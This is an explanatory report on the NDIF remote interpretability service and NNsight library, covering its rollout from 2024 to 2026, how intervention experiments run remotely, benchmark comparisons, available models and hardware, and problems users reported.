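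## How did NDIF go from pilot to public service, and what can researchers use now?

NDIF opened in stages. By February 2025 any researcher could sign up and run experiments on some of its models, but the team was still choosing who could test its largest model and its newest features. By March 2026 the website had a notice that NDIF "is now available" for research, free of charge.

### From selected testers to open sign-up

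Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published the first version of their paper in July 2024, two months after the NSF announced the award. They described NDIF as "a collaborative research platform" for work on very large models. According to NDIF's *Changelog* (2024), version 0.3 of NNsight came out on 29 August. This version improved the link to NDIF's server and let users train small additions to a model on that server.

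In December 2024, NDIF invited researchers to apply by 31 December for free access to its hosted Llama 3.1 405B in exchange for testing the system. The paper thanks "many early testers", but their number doesn't seem to be public. That winter, NDIF also took applications from students for a Summer Engineering Fellowship in Boston.

NNsight 0.4 came out on 3 February 2025, and NDIF moved its hosted models to the new version the same day. Users had to update before they could run anything remotely. This is a drawback of a shared service, because researchers with their own copy of a model can finish a project on the software they started with.

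The earliest dated offer of open access came on 20 February 2025, when NDIF announced that it was hosting DeepSeek R1 8B and 70B, "open for all researchers to experiment on". These are Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the much larger R1. NDIF may have opened other models earlier, since its notice of 3 February was for people who already ran experiments remotely, but those people could all have been testers.

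Bau's team presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Singapore in April 2025 and released a preliminary version of NNsight 0.5 on 20 June. In September, the team began recruiting for another selective pilot, this time of "hot-swapping", which lets users load models that NDIF is not already running. Applications closed on 1 October.

Nine days later, NDIF launched a public beta of Workbench, a web application for running experiments without writing code. NDIF advertised it as a way to explore a model with 405 billion parameters. So the public could now run at least some experiments on a model of the size that NDIF had offered only to selected testers ten months earlier.

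The team doesn't seem to have published a dated announcement of a general opening. It hadn't mentioned one in its posts by mid-October 2025, so the "now available" notice probably went up between then and March 2026. By April 2026 the team was also inviting users on its home page to deploy models on demand, "including checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The autumn pilot had been testing this feature. The best dates are therefore February 2025 for open access to some models and the winter of 2025–26 for the service as a whole.

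### One experiment, from laptop to answer

In the demonstration that turns "truth" into "lie", the researcher names Llama 3.1 8B in NNsight and opens a block of code with the prompt "The truth is the". The block sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to 10 at the last word of the prompt and saves the model's output. Adding `remote=True` makes NNsight use NDIF. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed three lines of code for this, compared with six in ordinary PyTorch.

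Nothing runs while the researcher is writing the block. When it ends, NNsight turns the instructions into what the team calls an intervention graph. The model itself is already a graph, C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and the edges E show which values go into and come out of which operations. The experiment adds a small graph of its own, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two kinds of edge connect them:

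- Getters run from V to A′ and carry a value out of the model into the experiment.
- Setters run from V′ to A and carry a value from the experiment back into the model.

Here, a getter takes the inputs to an operation in layer 16, the experiment changes three of them to 10, and a setter passes the altered values back. A second getter collects the model's final output. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment can't use a value from a late layer to change a value in an earlier layer during the same run.

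NNsight then converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF, which runs it inside the loaded model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the parameters. NDIF returns only the values the researcher asked to save, in this case the model's scores for possible next words. The researcher's computer picks the highest-scoring word and prints "lie".

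A user's change to a model lasts for only one run, so the next user finds the model unaltered. Users also cannot change the shared parameters, because NDIF gives them a copy to work with. Some jobs take only a fraction of a second.

Users can share a model without their jobs running at the same time. For example, eDIF, a European installation of NDIF's software, handled requests in the order they arrived. Since January 2026, NNsight has shown users whether a remote job is queued, running or completed, and how long it has spent at each stage, according to NDIF's *Releases* (2026).

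The paper describes the system before NNsight 0.5, which let users run any code inside the block. This change matters for safety because the ability to run arbitrary code had prevented users of Anthropic's Garcon from sharing a model. The argument that the graph keeps users apart therefore applies to the earlier design, and NDIF must now protect users at least partly by other means.

### How fast is it?

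Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with the usual arrangement, in which a researcher has a supercomputer node to themselves. They used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and a node with four H100 GPUs. They ran activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from a standard dataset that tests whether a model can work out which of two people is receiving something.

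Remote runs were faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more because NDIF already had the models in memory, which saved the time needed to load them. Apart from loading, the only difference was that NDIF added a communication delay, which was roughly the same for every model size. For small models, that delay was longer than the loading time.

This result is most relevant to people who run short, occasional experiments. Someone who loads a model once and works on it all day would save very little time, though they would also occupy the hardware all day. The timings cover only loading and patching, and exclude time spent waiting behind other users.

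The team also tested NDIF against Petals, a peer-to-peer system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. They ran private copies of both on the same server, with one A6000 GPU and a network connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two performed about equally well when running the model unmodified, but NDIF was much faster when the team changed the model's internals. Petals had to send activations to the researcher's computer and receive them back after the change, while NDIF made the change on the server and returned only the final measurement.

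A real Petals network, with volunteers' machines spread across the internet, would probably have performed worse than this private copy. But NDIF's advantage depends on the researcher needing only a small result. Many experiments need the raw activations, for example to train another program on them, and either system has to send those over the network.

The amount of data can be large. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each outputs 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes per number, saving every layer's output takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. A thousand prompts of 100 tokens each would produce 131 gigabytes, which would take 36 minutes to download at the speed of the Petals test.

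### What researchers can use now

In June 2026 NDIF listed one Delta node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each, 32 GPUs in total. Its page about the fabric also lists both types of node, but doesn't give the numbers. The home page showed four language models, two labelled "hot" and two "warm".

| Model | Label in June 2026 | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hot | 16 GB |
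| Llama 3.1 70B | Hot | 140 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Warm | 810 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Warm | 671 GB |

The figure for R1 is lower than Llama 405B's because DeepSeek released R1 mostly in 8-bit form, which uses one byte per parameter instead of two.

NDIF's page doesn't define the labels. "Hot" most likely means that a model is already in GPU memory, and "warm" that NDIF keeps it ready to load when someone asks for it. The memory figures support this reading, since the two warm models together need 1,481 gigabytes and the H200 node has only 1,128. Compressing Llama 405B to 8 bits as well would reduce the total to 1,076 gigabytes, but that would leave only 52 for activations and gradients, and researchers would be studying a slightly different model. The other way to load both would be to spread Llama 405B over five of the six A40 nodes, which would be slow and leave little room for anything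 else.

If that reading is right, the speed advantage in the paper doesn't fully apply to the models researchers most need NDIF for. The first person to request a warm model has to wait for it to load. If loading time kept growing in proportion to size, the 6 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B would become about five minutes for the 405-billion-parameter model. That is a rough guess for different hardware, but even a longer wait would be easier than finding a machine that can hold the model.

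The featured models are also getting old. By October 2026, Llama 3.1 had been out for 27 months and R1 for 21. That month, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) for one of its training tools covered much newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4.1 and Kimi K3. Even Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and would barely fit on NDIF's H200 node in its original 8-bit form.

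Users aren't necessarily limited to the featured models, since NDIF offers to deploy others on demand and keeps the full list on a status page. Other services offer newer models, but usually without access to their internals. For example, Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview* listed four open-weight models on that academic cloud in October 2026, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Researchers could use them only through a chat window or an ordinary programming interface.

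To run code on NDIF, a researcher installs NNsight and registers for a free key. Setting `remote=True` sends an experiment to the service, and this is still the method given on NDIF's *nnsight* download page for version 0.8.4 (November 2026). People who don't program can use Workbench.

NDIF's pages don't make clear who is eligible. Its *Get Started* page describes all the models as "open for public use". But its page about the fabric says the NSF-funded computers "will be available" to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator and create an account through CILogin, a service for logging in with a university identity. The future tense suggests that this rule may have been a plan when the team wrote the page. Researchers without a US affiliation or collaborator can't tell from these pages whether they have access, but they can use NNsight on other hardware.

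The published figures on use don't show how many people run experiments on NDIF, or how often. The June page mentions over 110 published papers, but that count covers both NDIF and NNsight, and many people run NNsight on their own machines. The team's GitHub page describes an automated system for finding papers "citing or using" either one, so if the figure comes from that system, some of the papers may only mention the work. NDIF also reported more than 1,200 members on its Discord server.

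### Problems that users have reported

There seems to be no public record of NDIF's outages or waiting times. In April 2026 NDIF had 51 open issues on GitHub for NNsight, 34 for Workbench and 13 for the server. Issues can be feature requests as well as faults, so these counts are a poor measure of reliability.

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of what NDIF's software is like to use. It reports on a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which ran the software on eight A6000 GPUs from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The team chose 16 researchers, based in seven European countries, from 29 applicants. Bau and Bortz advised the team, so the study was not fully independent of NDIF.

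Participants rated getting started and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and many preferred NNsight to a rival library, TransformerLens, mainly because they could run experiments remotely. About half estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. Those shares would fit a group of just six people, in which a single response could noticeably change the average ratings.

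The complaints are more informative, because a single user's report can show that a fault exists. Downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes. Models occasionally froze, and some running across several GPUs crashed. Users asked for software that handles lost connections and retries failed jobs. The service handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day, but errors appeared under heavy load.

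Models could not share a GPU either. GPT-2 Small needs about a quarter of a gigabyte for its parameters, yet it occupied a whole 48-gigabyte card. These problems occurred on a small university's server in 2025, and NDIF's own service on Delta may be more reliable. But slow downloads are a problem for any remote service that has to return raw activations.

Participants also wanted to switch between models during a session. NDIF had already planned this, and it announced the hot-swapping pilot about ten weeks after the German pilot ended. NDIF's January 2026 update made it easier to see what had happened to a remote job and fixed a fault that could make status checks fail. The update's notes don't mention automatic retries.
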